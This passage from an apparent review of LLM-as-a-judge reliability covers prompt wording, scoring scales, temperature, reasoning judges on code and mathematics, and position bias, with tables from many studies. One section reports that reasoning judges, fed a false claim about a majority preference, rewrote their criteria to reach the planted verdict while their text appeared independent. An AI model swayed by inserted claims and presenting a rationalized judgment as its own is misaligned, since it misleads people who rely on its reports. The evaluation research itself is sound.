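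The ensemble's improvement could come simply from the extra computation of making 12 calls. Naik and colleagues tested this by running the best single prompt 12 times and choosing the most favorable threshold afterwards. This was less accurate and less self-consistent than the ensemble. A single call with all the instructions merged into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. The benefit therefore depends on making different checks in separate calls.

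Repeating one prompt can still leave the final verdict unstable. If a judge accepts a doubtful proof two times in three, 12 runs produce 8 acceptances on average. That is exactly the threshold for acceptance, so another 12 runs could easily reverse the verdict. Verdicts from prompts that look for different faults are less likely to change together.

### Rubric order, score labels and example answers

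The three proof prompts set different standards, so some change in the verdict is reasonable. Prompt changes that keep the same standard also affect the verdict, though they shouldn't. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying such changes after they added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial advice assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

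Their baseline prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5, describes the scores in ascending order and contains no example answer. They then changed one feature at a time. They listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v, or added an example answer with a stated score. The answers being judged stayed the same, and the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, was zero. These are the shares of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, the largest of their four datasets:

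| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters as scores | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals as scores | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Example answer worth 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

The larger judges were generally steadier, though not always. Switching to Roman numerals changed 51.9% of Qwen3-32B's scores on the MT-Bench questions. The comparison did not include a second run of the unchanged prompt, so a small part of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

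A judge's scores can change without becoming less accurate. The GPT-4o scores that changed under the reversed rubric moved by about 1.2 points on average, and the judge's correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. Most of the changed scores were probably close calls between neighboring marks. Shifts of this size have little effect on a model's average over thousands of answers, but they matter more for a single answer near a pass mark or for a training reward.

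The example answer had the largest effect. When its stated score was between 1 and 4, some judges tended to give the same score to the answer they were grading, most clearly DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models. With a full-mark example, this tendency largely disappeared, and agreement with human scores was at or near its highest. A 45.5% change in GPT-4o's scores can therefore be an improvement, because the example gave the judge a good answer to compare against as well as a score. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend using only full-mark examples.

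Very little of this evidence clearly concerns mathematics or code. The study covers 5,421 answers from four general-purpose benchmarks and doesn't break down the results by subject. MT-Bench supplies 320 of the answers, and mathematics and coding are two of its eight equal categories, so they account for 80 answers, or 1.5% of the total. The other three benchmarks may include more mathematics and code. The flip rates could well be lower for clear-cut errors, because a judge that has found that a program crashes has less reason to switch between neighboring scores than one assessing the tone of an email.

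### The choice of scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on each scale. They could give fractional scores on every scale, so the 0–5 scale could express as much detail as the others.

The intraclass correlation measures agreement between two sets of scores. It is 1 when they are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher or ranks the items differently. The correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the often-used 0–10 scale.

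The best scale depended on the task, and the differences between scales were modest. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100). For judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, 0–100 was best. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

A model's own scores also shifted when only the scale changed. After conversion to a common range, agreement between each model's scores on the three scales averaged about 0.94 for sentence similarity but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B had the lowest agreement, at 0.479. It isn't safe to treat an 8 out of 10 from such a judge as a 4 out of 5, or to compare averages from two studies that used different scales.

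None of the six benchmarks is devoted to mathematics or code, so the study gives no firm reason to prefer 0–5 for either. Mahdavi and colleagues tested judges that scored several proofs to pick the best one, comparing a yes-or-no verdict with a seven-point grade and averaging 32 runs per proof in both cases. They found no consistent advantage for the seven-point grade, although earlier work had favored it. Judges using the seven-point grade did pick better proofs among the incorrect ones, which is useful for awarding partial credit but not for deciding whether a proof is right. One of the two test sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the result by more than three percentage points.

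### Spacing, paraphrase and equivalent wording

Changing an answer's layout or wording without changing its meaning shouldn't affect its score either. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds or removes blank lines, inserts extra spaces, indents lines or paraphrases the text, then checks whether the judge still gives the expected score. The tool also submits unchanged copies to measure variation between runs. The paper tests GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on school essays, scored from 1 to 6, and on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged across all four.

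| Version of the answer | Essays | HarmBench (safety) | FORTRESS (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines changed | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrase does, but this is hard to accept as a general rule. On the essays, judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of unaltered copies, so the drop to 35.0% after a change in blank lines is almost no evidence that blank lines matter. Formatting did lower results on HarmBench, by 7 to 18 points, but on FORTRESS paraphrase lowered them much more than formatting did. Most tests had only about ten items, so one item can move a judge's result by ten points.

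The same tests would need adapting for code. Extra blank lines are usually harmless, but indentation is part of Python's syntax. If changing it breaks a working solution, a judge would be right to change its verdict.

Yagubyan tested two wordings of the judging prompt. One began by calling the judge impartial, and the other asked for a fair and unbiased evaluator and added step-by-step instructions. Two small OpenAI models compared answers to each of ten questions 20 times with each wording, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed without any rewording, because when the votes are nearly tied, the majority can differ between one set of 20 and the next.

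### What temperature zero fixes

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. The temperature *T* controls how much chance enters into the pick:

*probability of token i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)*

Here *z_i* is the model's raw score for token *i*. As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the most probable token takes all the probability, and the model should produce the same text every time. But the raw scores still depend on the prompt. Suppose one wording makes a judge 55% likely to write "correct" and an equivalent wording makes it 45% likely. With ordinary sampling, both give mixed verdicts across runs. At temperature zero, the first always gives "correct" and the second always gives "incorrect", so rerunning either prompt would not reveal that the verdict depends on the wording.

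All the scoring changes that Li, Dou and colleagues measured occurred at temperature zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses terms from psychological testing to distinguish two kinds of reliability. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of one prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Lowering the temperature can improve test-retest reliability, but it does not establish parallel-forms reliability.

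Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make repeated runs identical. Servers process requests in varying batches and round numbers slightly differently, which can change the verdict in a close case, and companies sometimes update a model without notice. Norman and colleagues ran all their judges at temperature zero without reusing stored responses, and repeated runs still didn't always agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with itself was 0.988 on MT-Bench and 0.915 on JudgeBench.

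In Yagubyan's tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of runs that disagreed with the majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the servers, but the order of the two answers was randomized between runs, which could also explain it. Even a deterministic judge would change its choice about half the time if it always picked whichever answer came first. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini disagreed with the majority verdict in 50% of runs at temperature 0.

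Temperature can also have little effect on how often a judge contradicts itself in pairwise comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often small Qwen models contradicted themselves on the same pair of answers. On its hard questions, the 4B model's instability score stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, so random sampling can't be the main cause of these contradictions.

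### What repeated runs fix

If a judge's score is off by a constant bias *b* plus random variation with standard deviation *σ*, the expected squared error of an average over *n* independent runs is

*b² + σ² ÷ n*

Suppose a judge marks one point too high on average and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about the spread that Yagubyan measured on a ten-point scale. The typical error, which is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance, is 1.17 points for one run and 1.02 for the average of ten. Averaging more runs brings the error closer to one point but never below it.

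Taking a majority vote over repeated runs favors whichever pass-or-fail verdict the judge already gives most often, so it can make errors more likely. A judge that accepts a certain flawed proof on 70% of runs will accept it 78% of the time by a majority of three and 92% of the time by a majority of eleven. If it accepts the proof on only 30% of runs, the same votes reduce false acceptance to 22% and 8%.

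Yagubyan estimated how many runs it takes to find a judge's usual verdict, which may itself be wrong. A single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, a majority vote over three runs did so about 90% of the time, and a vote over eleven did so 95% of the time. On questions where the verdict often changed, it took 15 runs to reach 90%.

*LLM Judges as Raters* found the same limit in essay graders: repeating runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the judge's bias. Between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting, depending on the judge. But temperature had little effect on how harshly each judge marked. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 moved the average mark of all 11 judges by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

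Mahdavi and colleagues had a strong judge, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, grade 48 attempts at two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 attempts had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Taking a majority vote over five runs did not fix this.

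## Does reasoning before the verdict make a judge more reliable?

Judges built on reasoning models are clearly more accurate on code than earlier, ordinary models, and the best are also more accurate on mathematics. Asking an ordinary model for a short explanation first is less dependable. It helps small judges compare two answers, but it often makes their numerical scores worse. An explanation given after the verdict can't correct it, and asking for one can make a judge reject far more correct code.

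### Twenty-six judges on code

The broadest comparison on code comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*. They built 5,352 pairs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and the judge has to choose between them without running any code. There are three tasks:

- code generation (2,103 pairs): two programs for one problem, one of which passes every unit test while the other fails at least one
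- code repair (2,409 pairs): a faulty program with its error message and two attempted repairs, only one of which passes every test
- test generation (840 pairs): two proposed unit tests, each an input with an expected output, only one of which has the right output

Strong models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the answers, so the mistakes are often subtle. Each judge sees every pair in both orders and can't declare a tie. The scores below are average accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

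| Judge | Reasoning model | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 53.2 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 54.8 |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 67.1 | 69.6 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
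| QwQ-32B | yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |

All 17 reasoning models had higher average scores (62.6% to 82.1%) than any of the nine judges without trained reasoning (52.9% to 59.1%). Size did not make up for the lack of trained reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored nine points higher than Self-Taught-70B, a much larger model that Meta had trained specifically to judge.

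Jiang and colleagues gave the weaker group, the general-purpose models, the JudgeBench prompt, which has the judge write its own solution before comparing the candidates. The contrast is therefore mostly between prompted reasoning and reasoning learned in training. Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage of trained reasoning to self-verification, which means checking a step and going back when it fails.

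The reasoning models were also newer and probably better at programming, which could explain part of the gap. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are a closer comparison because they are the same size and both come from the Qwen2.5 family. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 10.5 points higher, even though Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had extra training on code.

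Further training as a judge can undo some of this. RM-R1-32B is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B trained further to write its own grading criteria for each question. It averaged 62.6%, five points below the original model. Jiang and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because data for judges mostly records general human preferences and contains little code. *JURIST* (2026) describes a judge that avoids this problem by learning to write comparisons of two programs, with a reward that depends on unit tests.

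All 26 judges date from mid-2025 or earlier. The conference version of *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) again reports on 26 judges and adds new stress tests. Newer judges very likely do better, but a high score on JudgeBench doesn't show by how much, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already nearly perfect on JudgeBench's coding problems when it scored 82.0% on code generation in CodeJudgeBench.

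### Why the hard pairs look so hard

On code generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 98.9% of the easy pairs correctly, 90.0% of the medium ones and 62.2% of the hard ones. On the hard pairs, 21 of the 26 judges scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. They included QwQ-32B at 49.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 43.9% and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at 36.6%.

These figures partly reflect how Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs. They had a group of top-performing models judge every pair, then classed as hard the pairs that few of those models got right. This rule produces low scores on the hard pairs even when the judges are only guessing. Suppose three judges flip coins, and a pair counts as hard if at most one of them picks the right answer. They will average 25% on the hard pairs and 75% on the rest, although no pair is harder than another.

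The real sorting reflected more than luck. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably too weak to be in the sorting group, so its 43.9% suggests that wrong programs that fool strong judges tend to fool weaker ones too. But AceCodeRM-7B, which outputs a score without any reasoning, did better on the hard code repair pairs (51.3%) than on the easy ones (37.4%). "Hard" here means hard for judges like those that did the sorting. The overall accuracies don't have this problem because they include every pair.

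### Order, ties, comments and authorship

Even when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, their accuracy differed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favored the second answer in all three tasks, while Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct answer came first in code generation but second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed least with answer order.

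Pointwise judging worked much worse than pairwise judging. When Jiang and colleagues had ten reasoning models score each program separately from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of pairs ended in a tie, even though one program in every pair was wrong. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs, lower in 7.3%, and the same as the wrong one in 46.6%. Counting each tie as half a success gives it 69.4%, compared with 76.9% when it saw the two programs together. Most of the loss came from ties. When its scores differed, they favored the correct program 86% of the time.

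Jiang and colleagues also report a significant but small decline in average accuracy across 12 judges, from 70.3% to 69.3%, when they removed the comments from the code. Two of the best judges, QwQ-32B and Claude 4 Sonnet, improved slightly. Showing the judges everything the coding model had written, including the text around the code, raised the average to 71.4%, probably because the extra text states what the program is meant to do. Such text can also mislead judges. In the 2026 version of the benchmark, every judge was sensitive to misleading comments and to variable names.

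Accuracy varied far more with the model that wrote the code. The same 12 judges averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that coding style or formatting may influence the judges. Difficulty is at least as likely to explain the gap in the averages. A problem enters the benchmark only if the coding model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, so a stronger model's pairs come from harder problems and contain subtler bugs. Style may still explain why the gap is wider for some judges, such as QwQ-32B, which scored 88.2% on Claude's code and 61.3% on Gemini's.

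The difference matters when a judge has to choose among several candidates. In a separate test with five attempts at each problem, a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs but 42.5% of the time when judging its own.

### How a short explanation can hide doubt

One way to break ties between scores is to use more of the information that the judge produces. The usual practice is to keep only the score that the model gives the highest probability (the mode) and ignore the other probabilities. The alternative is the mean:

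*mean score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + K × p(K)*

where p(k) is the probability of score k and K is the highest score. Suppose a judge scores two programs from 1 to 9. For the correct one, it gives a 7 a probability of 80% and a 3 a probability of 20%. For the wrong one, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The likeliest score is 7 for both, which is a tie, but the means are 6.2 and 5.4.

Now suppose the judge has to explain its reasoning before scoring, and it concludes that each program works. After either explanation, the probability of a score of 7 rises to perhaps 99%. The mean scores are then equal too, so they no longer reflect the judge's uncertainty about the second program, even though nothing has resolved it.

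Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found this effect in GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared prompts that did and didn't ask for a brief explanation before the verdict, on RewardBench and on the MT-Bench pairs where the human voters were unanimous. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers one at a time, adding an explanation reduced the standard deviation of its score probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used mean scores, dropping the explanation raised accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons.

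The effect depended on the form of the verdict. These are the accuracies on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code, using the mean in every case:

| Judge | Scoring separately, with explanation | Scoring separately, without | Choosing the better answer, with explanation | Choosing the better answer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
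| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 81.9 | 78.3 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.2 | 77.5 | 63.8 | 50.6 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 61.3 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 44.1 |

Dropping the explanation raised the small judges' results by 10 to 16 points when they scored answers separately, but lowered them by 13 to 26 points when they had to choose the better of two. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing answers demands more of a judge, so a weak model gains more from reasoning than it loses when the reasoning removes its uncertainty. For GPT-4o, dropping the explanation made little difference in either case.

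When judges scored each response separately on RewardBench as a whole, dropping the explanation gained an average of 6.5 points if the researchers used the mean of the judge's possible scores, but only 1.4 if they used the likeliest score. Someone who uses only the single score a judge outputs therefore has little to gain from leaving the explanation out. Someone who wants both an explanation and a usable average could sample several explanations and average their scores, which should restore some of the spread but takes more computation.

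*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also found that weaker judges benefit more from writing an explanation. When the prompt forbade one, Qwen3-30B's consistency on hard questions worsened by 52%, while a few stronger models, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly.

These findings are compatible with the results on CodeJudgeBench. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested ordinary models that wrote a few sentences before giving a score, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words and can notice a mistake in its own argument and start again.

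### Judging mathematics is a different skill from solving it

Results for university mathematics are similar but less clear-cut. *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov et al., 2024) collects problems from American university courses, mostly in calculus and algebra. Its companion test of judges, μ-MATH, uses 271 of these problems, each solved by four models, for a total of 1,084 solutions. Software that tests whether two expressions are equivalent confirmed many of the correct answers, and mathematicians labelled the rest. The judge receives the problem, the correct final answer and a solution, and must decide whether the solution's answer matches.

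Checking a solution against the given answer can be hard because one answer can take many forms. Half of x can appear as x/2 or 9x/18, and two correct integrals can look quite different yet differ only by a constant. One solution in the test differs from the given answer by 1/126, which the constant of integration absorbs.

Chernyshev and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) with recall (the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts):

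*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

They calculate it separately for correct and wrong solutions, then average the two. With their standard prompt, the best ordinary model scored 81.5% and the best reasoning model 90.1%. The table also shows what share of U-MATH's text-only problems each model could solve itself. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Problems solved | False acceptance | False rejection | F1 |
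|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 40.7 | 10.5 | 37.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | no | 68.7 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 69.3 | 15.3 | 23.0 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 71.7 | 15.3 | 21.5 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 89.2 | 29.2 | 10.8 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 91.3 | 7.8 | 22.7 | 84.3 |
| o1 | yes | 93.1 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 90.1 |

Reasoning models weren't always better judges. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored below Gemini 1.5 Pro because it accepted nearly twice as many wrong solutions. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, made half as many false acceptances as DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same developer, but about as many false rejections. Chernyshev and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found that it often fixated on small details of the given answer.

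Skill at solving problems isn't enough to make a model a good judge. Qwen2.5-Math 72B solved far more problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet the two were about equally good as judges and made opposite mistakes. On one question, both had to decide whether two expressions for a derivative were equal. Claude compared their form, saw polynomials of different degrees and rejected a correct solution. Qwen2.5-Math put the fractions over a common denominator and showed that the expressions matched, but it lost track of the steps specified in the prompt.

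Chernyshev and colleagues attribute such cases to a trade-off. A judge that follows long derivations can recognize a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but it also has more chances to reason its way to accepting a wrong one. A judge that stays close to the given answer avoids that mistake but misses valid alternatives. The two most accurate judges, o1 and o3-mini, were also among the most balanced, with nearly equal false acceptance and false rejection rates.

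Reasoning models were also less sensitive to the prompt in this test. Replacing a plain instruction to think step by step with a list of steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 from 69.8% to 81.5%, but changed no reasoning model's score by more than 1.4 points. This may be because the judges only had to compare a solution with a known answer. On olympiad proofs with no known answer to compare against, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score at high effort by 27 points.

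### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether asking a judge of code for more detail makes it more careful. They gave five models a correct and a buggy program for each of over 700 small Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The first prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a brief explanation. The third asked for a yes or no and then, if no, an explanation of the fault and a fix.

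These are the false rejection rates, in percent:

| Judge | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
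| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Asking for a fix made every model reject more correct code on all three collections. When the prompt asked for an explanation but no fix, GPT-4o and Llama rejected much more correct code, while Mistral rejected less. The stricter verdicts caught some extra bugs, but the models had missed few to begin with. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when asked only for a verdict and none when asked to explain, but its false rejections rose from 184 to 451 once the prompt also asked for a fix.

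In all three prompts the model gives its verdict before explaining anything, so the results don't show that reasoning makes judges worse. The prompt did change, and a request to describe and repair a fault suggests that there is one. The rates may also be somewhat too high. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some task descriptions allow more than one reading, so a judge may have rejected a program for failing a different but sensible version of the task.

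The explanations often look like attempts to justify a decision already made. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. Of these, 48.2% claimed a logic error, often without an input on which the program would fail, and 14.1% invoked a requirement that the task didn't contain. Some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o, used to check the explanations, found 61 contradictions in its own output and 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's. In 93% of its contradictions, GPT-4o had rejected the code and then described it as correct, while in 88% of Gemini's, the model had approved the code and then listed faults.

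A judge can correctly reject a program and still misidentify the bug. When GPT-4o rejected buggy HumanEval programs, its explanations gave the right symptom, such as a wrong output, in 98.2% of cases but the right type of bug in only 59.1%.

### Which biases survive reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested reasoning more cleanly, by switching it on and off in the same small Qwen3 models on 1,000 examples from RewardBench. With reasoning on, the judges were better at ignoring every irrelevant feature tested, including the order of the answers, their length, and labels naming a well-known system as the author. Without reasoning, they were especially vulnerable to length, with an average consistency of 73.9%.

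This protection has limits in larger models. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B with the original, and also tested GPT-4o. They gave the models pairs of answers that people had ranked by preference, and ten-option multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. Then they added something misleading, such as a false statement that most people favor the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this addition, with Emerton-DPO as the example of preference data.

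| Addition | R1, mathematics | V3, mathematics | R1, Emerton-DPO | V3, Emerton-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority for a wrong answer | 92 → 82 | 56 → 54 | 73 → 37 | 70 → 25 |
| False authority for a wrong answer | 94 → 91 | 60 → 33 | 68 → 81 | 54 → 57 |
| Irrelevant sentence in the correct answer | 97 → 97 | 57 → 59 | 68 → 56 | 70 → 40 |

On mathematics, R1 could work out the answer itself and mostly stuck to it. It couldn't do that on preference data, where a made-up majority opinion halved its accuracy. GPT-4o, which has no trained reasoning, lost less accuracy there, falling from 76% to 65%. R1 was also misled on some factual questions, where citing a false authority lowered its accuracy from 91% to 78% in chemistry and from 69% to 52% in history.

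Small differences in these results mean little, because the reasoning version of Llama scored anywhere from 37% to 57% on the mathematics questions, depending on the experiment, before Wang, Lou and colleagues added anything. It is also hard to explain why R1's accuracy rose after a false authority endorsed the wrong answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that a citation prompts the model to check more carefully.

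They also conclude that reasoning models favor the last answer. On Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek's R1 was right 60% of the time when the better answer came first and 85% when it came last. But the figures for V3, which is not a reasoning model, were 39% and 93%, so the preference probably comes from how DeepSeek trains its models rather than from reasoning. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers pushed the DeepSeek models further towards the second, perhaps because the phrase made it look like a considered conclusion. On mathematics, position made almost no difference to R1's verdicts.

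### Checking an answer and defending a verdict

Reasoning checks an answer when it includes a step that could show the answer to be wrong. For example, the faulty *second_largest* program from the sample prompts mishandles repeated values. A judge that works through the program on the list 5, 5, 3 will get the wrong result, and is then unlikely to pass it. If it only writes "the function sorts the list and returns the second-largest value", its reasoning just restates what the program was supposed to do.

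Reasoning models are better at working through a case like this, but on olympiad proofs even the leading ones sometimes restated a flawed step and approved it. More reasoning effort didn't always improve accuracy on these proofs, since the most accurate judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort.

When a task involves no calculation, a long chain of reasoning can end up justifying someone else's verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues read the reasoning that R1 and the Llama-based model produced after the false claims about the majority's choice. The models typically began with their own assessment, noted that it conflicted with the supposed majority, and then revised their criteria until the majority's choice came out ahead. The final text looked like an independent judgment. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what determines a model's output, but the fall in accuracy shows that the majority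 claim affected the verdicts.

A general instruction to check for bias helped somewhat. R1's accuracy on chemistry questions with a false majority rose from 81% to 92%, and the average for all five models rose from 50% to 58%. On the preference data chosen for the same test, where R1 had less to check against, its accuracy rose from 50% to 57%.

When a judge objects to a program, we can test the objection by running code. Jin and Chen suggest requiring the judge to cite the exact requirement that the program violates and to give an input on which it fails. They also built a filter for cases where the judge rejects a program and rewrites it. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions pass and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to a pass. It also does this if the original passes and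 the fix breaks it.

The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and no model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 points. Much of this improvement comes from the benchmark's own tests, and someone who already has good tests has little need for a judge. Without such tests, the filter would depend on model-written ones, and Jin and Chen don't report how well it works with those alone.

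## Does the order of two answers decide the winner?

Order often decides the winner when a judge can't tell which of two answers is better. On real coding choices, swapping the answers changed about 12% to 58% of verdicts from general-purpose models, depending on the model and the kind of task. Some judges favour the first answer and others the second, and the same judge's preference can change with the task. Judging each pair in both orders keeps either answer from benefiting from its position, but it can't correct a judge that picks the wrong answer both times.

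### How order tips a close decision

A simple model treats position as a constant added to whatever the judge makes of the content:

*probability of choosing the first answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(d + b))*

Here d is the judge's preference for the first answer based on content, and b is its preference for whichever answer comes first. A negative value of either favors the second answer. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting AI rankings for order effects, includes a position term like b.

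Suppose b, the pull toward the first answer, is 1. If the content favors the better answer with a strength of 3, the judge picks it 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second. If the strength is only 0.5, the figures are 82% and 38%. The same pull changes which answer usually wins only when the content weakly favors one of them.

The effect of order depends on how much difference the judge can detect between the answers. For example, two programs may be identical except for one missing check, which makes one of them wrong. If the judge doesn't detect the omission, the programs' order decides the winner.

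*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites two properties of language models that could make a judge favor an answer because of its position. Their attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the text affects the next word, tends to favor early text. They also use material at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than material in the middle. We can't predict from either property which position a particular judge will favor. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave verdicts that depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for only one.

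### The same judge can lean both ways

Most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 favored the first answer. The first large study devoted to the problem was *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which in its latest version covers 15 main judges and more than 150,000 verdicts. It uses three measures:

- repetition stability: how often repeated runs of one prompt give the judge's most common verdict
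- position consistency: how often the judge prefers the same answer after a swap
- preference fairness: a score from −1, if every verdict goes to the first answer, to 1, if every verdict goes to the second

On MT-Bench questions, GPT-4o almost always gave the same verdict when it judged the same pair of answers again in the same order. When the answers switched places, only 76% of its verdicts stayed the same, so chance can't explain most of the changes.

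Shi and colleagues also had judges compare design work, such as class diagrams and system architectures, using DevBench, a software-development benchmark. The table shows consistency and lean for some of the judges. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, is from an additional set of open models. A positive lean means the judge favored the second answer.

| Judge | MT-Bench: consistency | MT-Bench: lean | DevBench: consistency | DevBench: lean |
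|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
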